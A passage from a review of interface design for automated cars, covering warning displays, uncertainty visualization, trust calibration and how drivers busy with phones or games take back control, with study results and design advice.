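A light strip may also help drivers who later have to take over. In a study by Yang and colleagues, drivers whose LEDs indicated maneuvers, hazards and takeover requests took over better and watched the road more effectively than drivers whose strip lit up only for the request. Colley and colleagues, who summarize the study, worry that moving lights may also distract people.

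These results suggest using a light band to direct attention and text or an icon to explain the warning. Two participants in the four-display comparison suggested combining the light band with the head-up display. Another expected to start with a fuller display and switch to the light band alone once they had built up trust. That would also make it easier to learn what the light means, because passengers would have seen it alongside words many times before it appeared alone. No participant rode often enough to test this idea.

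### Words, colors and clutter

A text warning should state both what the car is doing and why. Giving both led to the safest driving in the experiment by Koo and colleagues described earlier, although giving only the reason produced the highest trust. Passengers in the four-display comparison rated stating the car's intention as slightly more reasonable than giving an explanation (5.40 against 4.85 out of 7), but opinions varied so widely that this small difference doesn't justify dropping either.

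Warning text has to be short. A car moving at a steady 30 km/h covers 17 meters in about two seconds, and someone reading at 240 words a minute needs 1.25 of those seconds to read "Vehicle brakes, child on street". "Braking: child" takes half a second to read and contains the same two facts. A takeover request should name the driver's action instead of the car's, as in "Steer left: lane closed".

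Color works best when people do not have to learn what it means. Colley and colleagues chose turquoise for the outline because it is easy to see at the edge of vision and people with color vision deficiencies can tell it from other colors. People recognize red and yellow as signs of danger, but a scale from yellow through orange to red requires them to judge shades, which some cannot distinguish well. A designer who uses color to rank threats should add a second cue, such as a thicker outline.

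Green needs particular care. Lorenz and colleagues compared marking the road in red where drivers should not go with marking a safe path in green, which shows the driver what to do. Drivers steered more consistently with the green path. Marking another road user in green, as with the pedestrian outlines imagined earlier, is riskier for a supervising driver. Lindemann and colleagues marked cars in green when those cars were giving way, which suits a passenger better.

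Before building their display, Lindemann and colleagues surveyed 51 people, most of whom said they would feel safer with more information but would not give up their view of the road for it. The researchers therefore kept the fixed panels away from the center, showed most of them only when relevant, and hid other elements when a threat was imminent.

Clutter can also hide hazards from anyone who has to drive or supervise. A graphic on the windshield can cause inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain sight because attention is elsewhere, even when the person is looking at the road. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) describes an early flight simulation in which two of eight pilots never noticed an aircraft moving onto the runway. In a driving study by Smith and colleagues, drivers were more likely to hit a braking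 car when graphics appeared in the middle of the windshield. Other experiments found that central graphics helped drivers stay in their lane, so the best position for text remains uncertain.

In two studies, by contrast, boxes around hazards made drivers less likely to miss a pedestrian or a braking car. If the driver may have to act, the middle of the windshield is therefore best reserved for markers on real hazards, with any text lower down or to one side. A passenger in a driverless taxi can tolerate more on the windshield, since the main drawback is a spoiled view.

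## Showing what the car sees, plans and is unsure about

Unlike warnings about a single hazard, some displays run for the whole drive, so an occupant can see that the car has detected a cyclist long before it has to brake. They also keep graphics in view during long uneventful stretches and show the software's mistakes.

### Three stages and their errors

Driving software first detects the people, vehicles and signs around the car, then predicts what the people and vehicles will do, and finally plans the car's path. A mistake at an early stage affects the later ones. If the car fails to detect a cyclist, it cannot predict where the cyclist will go or account for them when planning its path.

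A display can show the output of any stage. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) used a simulated windshield to test the designs in the table.

| Stage | What the occupant sees | How doubt appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Pedestrians and cyclists in red, vehicles in blue, signs in yellow | Color that flickers, covers only part of an object or is missing |
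| Prediction | Icons above pedestrians and arrows ahead of other vehicles | A yellow icon if a pedestrian's intention is unclear; arrows that turn from blue to pink as certainty falls |
| Planning | Arrows ahead of the car itself | The same change from blue to pink |

The detection display does not estimate confidence. A pedestrian the software only just detected looks the same as one it detected easily, and the occupant has to notice anything missing from the display. The arrows do include a confidence estimate, but the software also produces that estimate, so a blue arrow can falsely reassure people if the estimate is high and the software is wrong.

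Other displays sum up the whole system's uncertainty in a single gauge, such as a row of bars. A gauge is quick to read, but it doesn't show what the problem is.

### Predictions on a busy street

In the 2022 experiment, 216 people in the United States watched a video of a ride through the crowded center of Ulm, Germany, and imagined that the car was driving itself. Each person saw one of eight versions, which covered every combination of the three overlays, including no overlays. Vision software produced the detections and pedestrian icons, which contained mistakes, and the researchers drew the vehicle arrows by hand.

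The predictions did badly:

| Average rating | Without predictions | With predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental workload, 1 to 20 | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Too many graphics, 1 to 7 | 2.53 | 4.16 |
| The car recognizes all pedestrians, 1 to 7 | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| The car recognizes all vehicles, 1 to 7 | 5.73 | 5.02 |
| The car steers perfectly, 1 to 7 | 5.99 | 5.64 |

The steering was identical in every version, so its lower rating looks like the reverse of the halo effect in the four-display comparison. People who disliked the icons apparently thought less of the driving too.

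Colley and colleagues suggest that the icons made people compare the software's prediction about each pedestrian with their own. That would explain the extra workload and, because some of the icons were wrong, the lower opinion of the car.

Showing the car's planned path also lowered trust, from 3.54 to 3.11 on a five-point scale. The detection colors had little effect by themselves, but among people who saw the planned path, those who also saw the colors reported understanding the situation better.

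Even so, the article recommends showing all three stages together and letting occupants switch each one off. It also says the extra information had no significant negative effects, which is hard to reconcile with the ratings above.

### Drawing doubt as a color

Designers can show uncertainty in a graphic in many ways, such as blurring it, fading it or making it flash. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) tested 11 of these methods on 46 people, using graphics laid over a picture of a road. One group saw the graphics as showing uncertainty about the car's steering, and the other as showing uncertainty about its braking and accelerating.

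For each method, participants put three pictures in order of urgency. Their score was the fraction of the three pairs they put in the expected order, so 1 meant a perfect order, 0 meant the exact reverse, and random sorting would average 0.5. Participants also rated each method's suitability from 0 to 100.

Hue, which ran from blue through purple to red, came first on both measures. It scored 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for braking, with suitability ratings of 83 and 79. Transparency had the next-highest suitability rating for steering, at 68. Grain, the coarseness of a pattern, scored only 0.52 for braking. Its scores were spread so widely that most people must have chosen a clear order, with about half choosing the reverse of the others. In a car, such a signal could be worse than one nobody understands, because half the drivers would read it backward.

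For size, lightness, saturation and sharpness, people chose the opposite order to the one found in earlier research on maps. Uncertain data looks natural on a map when it is faint and blurred, but people expect uncertainty to stand out in a car because it means the driver may soon have to act.

The researchers asked about urgency because people in pilot tests had struggled to understand uncertainty and reliability. The results therefore show that red seems more urgent than blue, but not that a driver who sees red will correctly judge how likely the car is to fail. Participants also compared still pictures side by side, while a driver in a moving car has to recognize one color with no others to compare it to.

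*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) later tested such graphics in motion. In the first of its two studies, 280 people each watched one two-minute simulated ride. Twelve groups saw the predicted paths as a line, a double line or a widening cone, with or without a change from blue to red, and with or without fading toward the far end. A thirteenth group saw no paths.

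According to the article's abstract, color conveys uncertainty best, but the results show no clear winner. No design significantly changed trust, perceived safety or workload. Fading made the system harder to understand, although transparency had been fairly popular in the 2018 comparison. One participant thought people could mistake the double lines for headlights. With about 20 people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large difference between two designs. Colley and colleagues chose a colored line for their next study partly because of the 2018 findings, so the evidence for color still comes mostly from those 46 people.

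### The car's own path

In the second 2023 study, 238 new participants watched a nearly seven-minute video from a car with cameras, radar and laser sensors. Real software predicted where other vehicles would go over the next three seconds and planned the car's own path. Participants saw the car's planned path, the other vehicles' predicted paths, both or neither.

People who saw the car's own path trusted it more (3.71 against 3.41 out of 5) and found it slightly clearer what the car would do next. Neither kind of path affected workload.

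The results section reports no significant difference in perceived safety, although the abstract also says that other vehicles' predicted paths improved it. The car's own path had the effect closest to significance. Other vehicles' predicted paths did raise ratings of the car's steering, from 5.51 to 5.93 out of 7, and of its braking and accelerating, from 5.24 to 5.67. But a person was driving when the researchers recorded the video, so these were ratings of a human's driving.

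People who watched the car's predictions for seven minutes rated its ability to predict about the same as people who never saw them. On a standard dataset of recorded traffic, the same method's predictions for three seconds ahead were off by an average of at least 4.19 meters, roughly the length of a car, though it may have done better in the video. Showing the software's output therefore doesn't guarantee that viewers will judge it accurately.

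### Why the two experiments disagree

Showing predictions looked harmful in 2022 and mildly helpful in 2023, most likely because the earlier display included pedestrians and the later one covered only vehicles. A vehicle usually follows its lane, so a line drawn ahead of it tends to look right. A pedestrian at the curb may do anything, and an icon that keeps changing draws attention to the software's difficulty in predicting what they will do. The 2022 street was also busier, so there were more graphics to read.

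That explanation is still a guess, because the 2022 experiment always showed the pedestrian icons and the vehicle arrows together. Showing each alone on the same video would test it.

The results for the car's own path are harder to reconcile, because showing it lowered trust by 0.43 points in 2022 and raised it by 0.30 in 2023. A rough calculation from the published spreads puts the difference between these effects at about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A path through a crowd may worry people unless they can also see that the car has detected the crowd, and half of the 2022 groups that saw the path were not shown this. The 2022 path was also hand-drawn, while the 2023 path came from real planning software.

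Later papers can hide the disagreement. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, for example, cites the 2022 experiment as finding that the planned path increased trust, but the experiment found the opposite.

### A gauge beside a film

Passengers can ignore a display of the car's uncertainty without much harm, but a driver under conditional automation may need it to prepare for a takeover request, even while watching something else. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) studied 215 people in a driving simulator. While the car drove itself for about 14 minutes, participants watched short documentaries on a partly transparent head-up display and pressed a button whenever they noticed special roadside signs.

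The researchers produced the car's uncertainty by combining ratings from 18 experts, rather than taking it from driving software. The experts had watched the drive and continuously rated how unstable the situation was.

One group saw only the documentaries. A second group also saw bars beside the picture. The bars grew and turned from green to yellow to red as uncertainty rose. For a third group, the words "check environment" replaced the picture when uncertainty was high, while the sound continued. A fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

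| Group | Time looking at the video area | Part of that time when uncertainty was not high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

The bars alone did not draw people's gaze to the road. The increase of 39 seconds could be due to chance, but the researchers also saw this group look up late when a pedestrian seemed about to step out near the end of the drive. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the bars worked as an optional hint, leaving people to decide whether to stop watching. Green bars may also have given people a reason not to check.

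The interruptions cut the time spent looking at the video by 97 seconds. About four-fifths of that reduction came while the video was playing normally, so people evidently kept checking the road without a prompt. Adding the bars did not reliably change the total viewing time. The groups rated the system's usability similarly and remembered the documentaries about equally well.

Gerber and colleagues reported no takeover results, so it is unknown whether any of this improves takeovers. Looking at the road more did not help people notice more of the roadside signs. The road was also visible through the video, so people looking at the video area may occasionally have been looking at the traffic behind it.

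Two 2013 experiments with simpler displays provide some evidence on takeovers. In one by Beller and colleagues, drivers shown a symbol of an unsure face had more time left before a collision when they took over. In the other, by Helldin and colleagues, drivers shown a gauge with seven bars took over faster. Neither experiment's design included an everyday activity such as watching a film, during which the 2024 bars failed to attract attention.

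### Three days with an imperfect display

Most of these studies lasted under half an hour, so they can't distinguish a lasting benefit from the effect of novelty. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) followed 50 people for three days. Participants watched an eight-minute commute through Ulm each morning and another each evening, with detection colors and pedestrian icons much like those used in 2022.

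Average trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third, on a five-point scale. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3. Workload and self-rated situation awareness did not change significantly.

Nobody watched the same commutes without the display, so people may have become more comfortable just from watching six uneventful rides. Jansen and colleagues cite a simulator study in which trust stayed level over five days of automated driving. That counts somewhat against this explanation, but the simulator study had different participants and drives. Everyone also saw the videos in the same order, so easier traffic on the third day could also have made people more comfortable.

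Of the 25 people who left comments, ten described errors and nine complained about clutter or flicker. The software had marked a statue as a person and missed people at a bus stop. One participant reported headaches from the flickering icons. Several wanted simpler graphics or a way to adjust the level of detail, and some wanted to see where the car was about to go.

Some participants said that detection got worse in the evening, when the software mistook lights for signs. But as a group, participants rated the car's detection of vehicles slightly higher in the evening than in the morning (5.84 against 5.68 out of 7), and they trusted the car slightly more. The researchers did not count the software's errors in each video, so the higher ratings may have been accurate, or participants may have been more confident in the software when it performed worse.

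### How an algorithm chose the display

People differ in how much they want to see, so an algorithm could find a display for each person. The 2026 three-day study did this with multi-objective Bayesian optimization, which looks for good designs by learning from a small number of ratings.

The algorithm controlled 16 settings. Some turned graphics on or off, such as the detection colors, the pedestrian icons, the car's own path or vehicles hidden behind buildings. Others set a graphic's size or transparency. Even with only two values per setting, there would be 65,536 possible displays, too many for anyone to try.

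A participant who started without a suggested design went through these steps on the first day:

1. The algorithm picked a display at random. The participant took a simulated 33-second ride with it and rated workload, trust, predictability, perceived safety, usefulness, satisfaction and looks.
2. After five random displays, the algorithm estimated how the participant would rate the displays they had not seen, and how sure each estimate was.
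3. It chose the next display by weighing a high expected rating against the chance to learn about an untried part of the range.
4. The participant rode with that display and rated it, and the algorithm revised its estimates. This happened ten times.
5. The participant took a new three-minute ride with the final display and rated it.

The goals can conflict, so the algorithm looks for a set of possible compromises rather than a single highest score. Suppose display A scores 2.0 for perceived safety with a workload of 8, and display B scores 1.5 with a workload of 4. Neither is better on both counts, so the algorithm keeps both. It can rule out a display that scores 1.4 with a workload of 6, because that display is worse than B on both counts.

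Other participants began with a design by experts or one they had made themselves, which replaced the random rounds. This saved time but did not lead to a better final display. Two further groups skipped the first day's optimization and simply used the experts' average design or their own, and another group had no display at all. (The paper mentions 20 rounds in one place, but its detailed procedure gives 15 for a random start and 10 for the others.)

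After the first day, the researchers randomly split everyone who had a display. One half kept theirs unchanged. For the other half, the algorithm made one more round of adjustments on each of the next two days. The averages for people whose displays kept changing were:

| Rating | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental workload, 1 to 20 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Perceived safety, −3 to 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
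| Trust, 1 to 5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Usefulness, 1 to 7 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

Among people whose display did not change, perceived safety stayed about level, but ratings of usefulness and looks fell. People who like a display on the first day may therefore no longer like it on the third, even when it was made for them.

The evidence that continued adjustment helps is stronger for some ratings than for others. Over the three days, the difference between the two halves grew for workload, perceived safety, usefulness, satisfaction and looks. It did not grow reliably for trust, although the half with continued adjustment reported higher trust overall. Most of the improvement in workload and perceived safety came between the first and second days, which the researchers interpret partly as an effect of novelty and repeated exposure. Three days is also short compared with the years that people keep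 a car.

### Does transparency calibrate trust?

Researchers who favor transparency argue that people cannot judge a car's ability without seeing some of its workings. A passenger who sees the software miss a cyclist learns something about its limits that they would not learn from a smooth ride. On this view, lower trust can be a success. In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, drivers who saw the bars trusted the car less but took over faster, and the researchers argued that these drivers' trust was better calibrated. Colley and colleagues cite evidence that explaining a system well can prevent a loss of trust after it malfunctions.

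Graphics have two drawbacks. They take effort to read, as the pedestrian icons did in the 2022 study, and people may respond by ignoring them. They can also reassure people about things they do not show. For example, displaying predicted paths improved ratings of a human driver's steering. In the 2025 study, trust rose over the three days even though the software kept making visible mistakes.

Both sides can cite changes in trust, but such changes do not show whether people's trust came to match the car's actual performance more closely. The 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026 studies measured only how much people trusted the car. Gerber and colleagues measured gaze and usability, and Kunze and colleagues measured sorting and preference, so neither tested trust. Beller's and Helldin's experiments come closer because they recorded takeovers as well as trust, but a faster takeover is only indirect evidence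 that trust matched performance.

In 2022, Colley and colleagues inferred that people overtrust automated cars, because ratings were high without any display and fell when the predictions appeared. But the ratings may have fallen because the display was cluttered. The prediction errors also came from software working on video from a single phone camera, so a real car with several kinds of sensor might deserve the higher rating.

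A direct test needs cars of different ability, as Colley and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose people ride in a car that misses one pedestrian in a thousand and in another that misses one in fifty, and without a display they rate their trust in both at 3.5 out of 5. One display changes the ratings to 4.2 for the better car and 2.8 for the worse one. It helps people tell the cars apart, but their average trust is still 3.5, so a study that reported only the average would show no effect. A second display changes the ratings to 4.2 and 4.1. It would look like a success because the average rises to 4.15, even though trust in the worse car rises almost as much as trust in the better one.

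The same problem affects displays that an algorithm adjusts based on people's ratings. If hiding a flickering icon makes someone trust the car more, the algorithm will tend to hide it, even when the flicker accurately shows poor detection. This may be acceptable for a passenger in a driverless taxi. In a car that relies on its driver, the designer should prevent the algorithm from changing the graphics that show the system's limits and let it adjust only the rest.

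## Interrupting someone who is busy with another task

A takeover request under conditional automation will usually reach a driver who is busy with another task. Research on distraction traditionally treats driving as the main activity and a phone call as the interruption. In *Interrupted by my car?*, Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues (2019) instead treat driving as an interruption to activities such as messaging or gaming. The interruption lasts, in their view, until the person has returned to that activity.

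### The ten stages

Suppose a driver is typing a message on her phone while her car travels at 100 km/h, and the car receives a report of roadworks 2 kilometers ahead. The table shows what happens at each of the ten stages. Its last column combines advice from Janssen and colleagues with ideas from the experiments described below.

| Stage | What the driver does | How design can help |
| --- | --- | --- |
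| 1. Alert | Hears that she will have to drive | Alert her early, through several senses |
| 2. First break from the task | Looks up in the middle of a sentence | Repeat the alert on the phone |
| 3. Orienting to the road | Looks for the roadworks and checks the next lane | Show only the facts this takeover requires |
| 4. Suspending the task | Finishes the sentence and puts the phone down | Provide a place for the phone within reach |
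| 5. Taking control | Grips the wheel and presses a button | Make the way to take over obvious |
| 6. Driving | Steers through the roadworks | Leave time to steady the car beforehand |
| 7. Ending the drive | Hands control back | Confirm that the automation is driving |
| 8. Leaving the traffic | Watches the road until she trusts the car again | Keep that confirmation in view |
| 9. Orienting to the task | Picks up the phone and rereads the message | Mark the place where she stopped |
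| 10. Resuming | Types the next word | Keep the draft as she left it |

The order is not strict. After first looking up, she may switch several times between the road and the phone before putting it down, a pattern Janssen and colleagues call interleaving. She may do the same on the way back, typing a few words and then checking that the car is still driving properly. An interruption can also begin without an alert, for instance if she notices the rain getting heavier. She will then probably get through the later stages faster because she already knows something about the conditions.

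Designers can most safely save time while the driver is noticing the alert and putting down her phone, because she learns nothing about the road during either step. Hurrying her is riskier while she is working out what is happening on the road. Janssen and colleagues imagine a driver who gets only 10 seconds' notice, looks up briefly and misses a merge just before the roadworks. A display can shorten the search by showing which lane is closed, but the driver still has to check that the other lane is free.

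The phone may keep distracting the driver after she has put it down. Janssen and colleagues cite a study of ordinary driving in which people still reacted more slowly up to 27 seconds after using a device. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer as steadily as in ordinary driving. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 1.1 kilometers in 40 seconds. An earlier alert, when the car can give one, is therefore worth much more than getting the driver back to the wheel half a second sooner.

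It is hard to say how much time each improvement would save. Janssen, Praetorius and Borst, who present software for predicting the timing of the stages in *PREDICTOR*, note that researchers have studied the minimum time for a whole takeover far more than the effects on each stage.

### Whether drivers go back to the task

*How Will Drivers Take Back Control in Automated Vehicles?* (Nagaraju, Ansah and colleagues, 2021) tested the stages drivers go through before they start driving, using 19 students. While a simulated car drove itself, participants played a guessing game with an experimenter by typing messages. They then heard that a narrow road and a merge lay ahead, and had either 15 or 30 seconds to take control. An emergency alert followed when 8 seconds remained.

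In 71 of the 110 takeovers, participants looked at the road and then returned to the game before taking control. They did this in 49 percent of takeovers with 15 seconds' notice and 80 percent of those with 30 seconds. The table shows how far they got with the game.

| After the first alert | 15 seconds' notice | 30 seconds' notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped playing at once | 19 | 12 |
| Played on but did not finish the game | 29 | 19 |
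| Finished the game and stopped | 7 | 13 |
| Finished the game and started another | 0 | 11 |

People finished their game in 24 of 55 takeovers with the longer notice, compared with 7 of 55 with the shorter one. But in 11 of those 24 cases, they immediately started a new game. In 19 of the 110 takeovers, time ran out before they took control. People might respond more promptly in a real car, since these students were playing a driving game on an empty road and six of them had no driver's license.

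Returning to the interrupted task does not necessarily make the driving worse. Ch, Fortier and colleagues (2024) ran two simulator experiments on texting in *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* In the first, 24 licensed drivers read news items, answered personal questions or wrote directions on a phone, and had 10 or 30 seconds to take over. Whether drivers went back to texting depended on the time they had and, in the second experiment, on the priority of each task. The mental difficulty of the texting made no difference. Going back to the phone affected when drivers took over, but not how steadily they drove afterwards. The first experiment used a straight highway with a single car ahead at constant speed, so if drivers had missed something, it was unlikely to show in their driving.

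### Which tasks slow a takeover

Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, combined experiments on conditional automation to find out which features of a task lengthen takeover time. They expressed each effect in standard deviations, so if takeover times in an experiment have a standard deviation of one second, an effect of 0.63 means a delay of about 0.6 seconds.

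| Comparison | Studies | Increase in takeover time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing an active task instead of monitoring the drive | 12 | 0.66 |
| Having to put something down first | 11 | 0.63 |
| Doing a visual task instead of a non-visual one | 9 | 0.33 |
| Doing a task less similar to driving | 22 | 0.10 |

All four effects were statistically significant, though the last was very small. Among the task features, occupying the driver's hands had the largest effect, about twice that of taking the driver's eyes off the road.

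To measure similarity, Shi and Bengler noted whether each task involved handling words, appearances or spatial layout, directing one's actions, or deliberately recalling facts. Driving and Tetris, the game of fitting falling blocks together, both involve appearances, layout and directing actions. Listening to music involves only the part of memory that handles words and sounds, so it is much less like driving.

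Under multiple resource theory, which concerns doing two things at once, the overlap between the mental resources used for Tetris and for driving would be a disadvantage. But the overlap may help a driver who stops playing before she starts to drive, because the resources she needs are already in use. Music has a different advantage, because a driver who is listening to it can watch the traffic and so begin part of the work of taking over before the request.

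A test-track experiment by the same researchers supports the idea that similarity helps. In *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior* (Shi and Bengler, 2022), members of the public rode in a car whose automation was simulated by a human driver. They played Tetris, watched a documentary, and read a text and typed a summary. After about 15 minutes of each task, they received a request to take over. They took longer to do so after the documentary or the text than after Tetris, although a designer judging the tasks by name alone might have expected the fast game to cause the longest delay.

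Task names such as "reading" or "watching a film" predict takeover time poorly because each covers very different situations. Reading takes both hands if the driver is holding a paperback, but neither if the same page is on a fixed screen. A single feature can also mislead. Watching a film and watching the scenery are both visual, as Shi and Bengler point out, but only the second gives the driver a view of the traffic. Scoring several features also lets a designer make a reasonable guess about an app that no experiment has covered. The meta-analysis did not directly compare how well features and names predict takeover time, so the case for features rests on this reasoning and on results like the one with Tetris.

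These features predict how soon drivers take over, which may differ from how well they do it. Lee and colleagues studied ten realistic tasks and found that mentally demanding ones led to worse control of steering and speed, while the tasks' physical and visual demands had no significant effect (as described by Ch and colleagues). Wandtner (2018), in *Non-driving related tasks in highly automated driving*, a thesis with four simulator studies, found that handheld tasks that needed the eyes were particularly harmful to takeovers, but that mental demand also mattered. A rule against holding a phone would therefore address only part of the problem.

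For tasks that involve holding something, Shi and Bengler suggest letting people use their apps without picking up a device, or giving them somewhere to quickly put down a book or a drink.

### Putting the alert on the device

A driver looking at a tablet can read a message on it before she looks up. In *Interaction design for nomadic devices in highly automated vehicles*, Lapoehn, Dziennus and colleagues (2016) tested this with 33 people in a simulator. Participants looked for the largest of many circles on a seven-inch tablet while the car drove toward a closed lane.

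Each person tried three designs. The first showed a takeover request on the dashboard and played a sound 10 seconds before the automation reached its limit. The second also showed the request on the tablet, locked its screen and muted its media. The third added an announcement of the roadworks on the tablet 26 seconds before the limit, and then showed the remaining distance. Times in the table are the seconds left before the limit, so higher figures are better.

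| Measure | Dashboard only | Request also on tablet | Early notice as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time left when hands reached the wheel | 6.80 s | 6.92 s | 17.0 s |
| Time left when the driver took control | 4.49 s | 5.55 s | 10.28 s |
| Maximum acceleration | 2.27 m/s² | 1.53 m/s² | 1.23 m/s² |
| Drivers who failed to take over | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 33 |

Drivers took control about a second sooner when the request was repeated on the tablet. They put their hands on the wheel at almost the same time in both designs, a little over 3 seconds after the request, so most of the gain came between touching the wheel and taking control. The sound was probably enough to make people look up and reach for the wheel, while the message on the tablet may have helped them understand what to do next. The muted media or locked screen could also explain the gain, because the experiment did not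 test the message without them.

Early notice had a much larger effect. Some drivers took over before the request appeared, and maximum acceleration was significantly lower than with either of the other designs. However, Lapoehn and colleagues did not test early notice on the dashboard, so much of this benefit may have come from the extra 16 seconds and not from the tablet. The designs did not differ significantly in the number of failed takeovers. When a driver failed to take over, the simulated car pulled into the emergency lane and stopped.

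Repeating a request on the phone is a sensible addition to the car's own alerts but should not replace them, because it works only if the phone is linked to the car and does not help if the person is reading a printed book.

### Letting people reach a stopping point

People prefer to leave a task at a natural breakpoint, such as just after sending a message, because they have less to remember. Janssen and colleagues cite experiments in which switching at such points reduced stress and mental workload. They suggest an early alert that lets the driver choose when to stop. In Wandtner's last study, explicit early notices helped drivers manage their tasks in this way, and drivers rated the notices highly.

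The car could instead choose when to interrupt. In *Let Me Finish before I Take Over*, Wintersberger, Riener and colleagues (2018) proposed a system that times takeover requests to the boundaries between tasks and shows them on the driver's phone or tablet. After a simulator study with 18 people, they concluded that such requests could reduce stress, improve takeovers and increase acceptance and trust. The sample is small, and the system depends on the car being able to detect what is happening on the device.

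Whichever method a designer chooses, the delay needs a limit:

longest safe delay = time until the automation's limit − time budget the driver needs

The typing driver's car will reach the roadworks in 72 seconds. If she needs a time budget of 15 seconds, the car can wait up to 57 seconds for her to send the message, minus a margin for uncertainty about where the roadworks begin. If a load falls off a truck 8 seconds ahead, she has less time than she needs, so the car has to issue the request at once, even if she is in the middle of a word.

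A sudden hazard leaves a driver no time to finish another task. In *Tunneled In* (2017), 30 people were playing a tablet game when a simulated car's automation stopped 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a curve. Janssen and colleagues cite this among studies suggesting that drivers need at least 5 to 8 seconds' warning. Rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive within a lane under set conditions, require that drivers get 10 seconds to take over, according to *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge*, a report published by the British government. A driver who uses six of those seconds to finish a sentence has four left to look up, understand the road and act.

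Janssen and colleagues therefore advise that drivers respond immediately by default under conditional automation and have more discretion at Level 4. The immediate-response default is compatible with the two-stage warnings described earlier if it applies only to the second alert.

Some tasks have no useful stopping point. A film may run for another hour, and a social media feed never ends. People can also become so absorbed in one task that they stay with it when another has become urgent, which psychologists call cognitive lock-up. The 11 new games in the experiment by Nagaraju and colleagues show that people do not always stop at a breakpoint. After the early notice, a linked phone could let the driver finish the current game or message but block the next one.

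### Vibration cues during a game

Another approach is to keep people informed without interrupting them. The *Fruit Ninja* experiment described earlier, in which players received traffic information through vibrations, comes from Pandey's 2021 thesis, which went online in 2026. Pandey analyzed results from 134 students. Those in the cue groups wore a band on the upper arm and spent 10 minutes learning five vibration patterns, which represented an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road. Each pattern came 25 seconds before the event.

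| Average | With cues | Without cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events identified, out of 5 | 4.33 | 3.25 |
| Times the player looked up | 36 | 134 |
| Games played | 9.40 | 9.36 |
| Game score | 120 | 109 |

The differences in the game could easily be due to chance, so attending to the cues did not clearly make players do worse. Over about 16 minutes of driving, players with cues looked up roughly once every 26 seconds, compared with once every 7 seconds for those without.

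The better answers show that people could remember what a vibration meant, and some remembered until the end of the drive. They are weaker evidence of general awareness, because a player who recognized the pattern for a closed road could name the event without seeing the road, while a player without cues had to notice the closure on the screen. On questions about what would happen next, the cues significantly improved answers for only one of the five events, though some of these questions had few answers to compare.

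The patterns also had to be easy to tell apart. Some participants confused the roadworks cue with the animal cue, and roadworks was the only event that the cue groups did not identify significantly more often than the other groups did. People would probably find 20 such patterns harder to tell apart than four.

Looking up less mostly benefits a passenger in a driverless taxi, who can enjoy the game without losing track of the trip. Under partial automation, it is clearly a risk. The effect is harder to judge under conditional automation. A glance from 20 seconds ago does little to help a driver decide whether the next lane is free now. But frequent glances may give her a better sense of how busy the road is, and a cue about roadworks gives no information about vehicles beside her.

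The greater danger is an event that the car misses, as in the earlier example of pedestrian outlines. Every event in Pandey's experiment had a cue, so players had good reason to rely on the vibrations. The experiment could not test the effect of a missing cue, because the drives were recordings and nobody had to take control. Another experiment could do so by leaving out a cue and then requiring a takeover.

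There is some evidence that vibration can help when drivers take over control. Pandey describes a study by Telpaz and colleagues in which a vibrating seat showed drivers where vehicles were approaching from behind. When drivers had to change lanes right after taking control, they reacted faster and more efficiently, and they checked their mirrors more systematically. The cues seem to have guided where drivers looked when it mattered, which is a better goal than simply getting them to look less.

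### Going back to the message

A driver who stops writing a message mid-sentence to take over the car has to work out what she was going to write when she returns to it. Theories of interruption assume that memory of a suspended task fades exponentially, so if half of it is gone after one minute, three-quarters will be gone after two. A short drive should therefore make the message easier to resume, but she also needs time to prepare to take over and to steady the car. Janssen and colleagues suggest putting most of the extra time before the takeover, when she can still finish the message and look at the road between words.

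Janssen and colleagues describe an experiment by Brumby and colleagues in which people made fewer errors when they had to wait before resuming an interrupted task, perhaps because the wait gave them time to remember where they had been. But in another study, such delays seemed to encourage people to drop the original task and start something else. Marking the driver's place in the text looks safer than locking the screen, since it helps her remember without keeping her from the message.

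Researchers have measured how people return to an interrupted task much more often in offices and laboratories than in automated cars. Nagaraju and colleagues collected data on this stage but analyzed only the stages up to driving, so their game results are a rough substitute. With 30 seconds' notice, participants attempted 6.53 items on average and guessed 5.64 correctly, compared with 6.11 and 4.95 with 15 seconds' notice. But participants given the longer notice also took control about 9 seconds later at each of three takeovers, which gave them up to 28 more seconds to play. That alone could account for the extra items, so the results do not show that a better stopping point made the game easier to resume. Ch and colleagues found that going back to the phone before taking over made no difference to how many questions drivers attempted.

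A direct measurement would start when the automation takes over again and record the time to the first keystroke, the amount of rereading and the errors that follow. The time to the first keystroke would not be enough, because a driver who starts typing at once may have forgotten what she meant to say. The researchers would also have to record when she stops checking the road, because she will return to her message late if she does not trust the handover and too soon if she wrongly believes the car is driving.

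Making the task easy to resume may also help while she is still driving. If she knows her phone will save her place, she has less reason to go over the unfinished sentence in her head as she steers through the roadworks.

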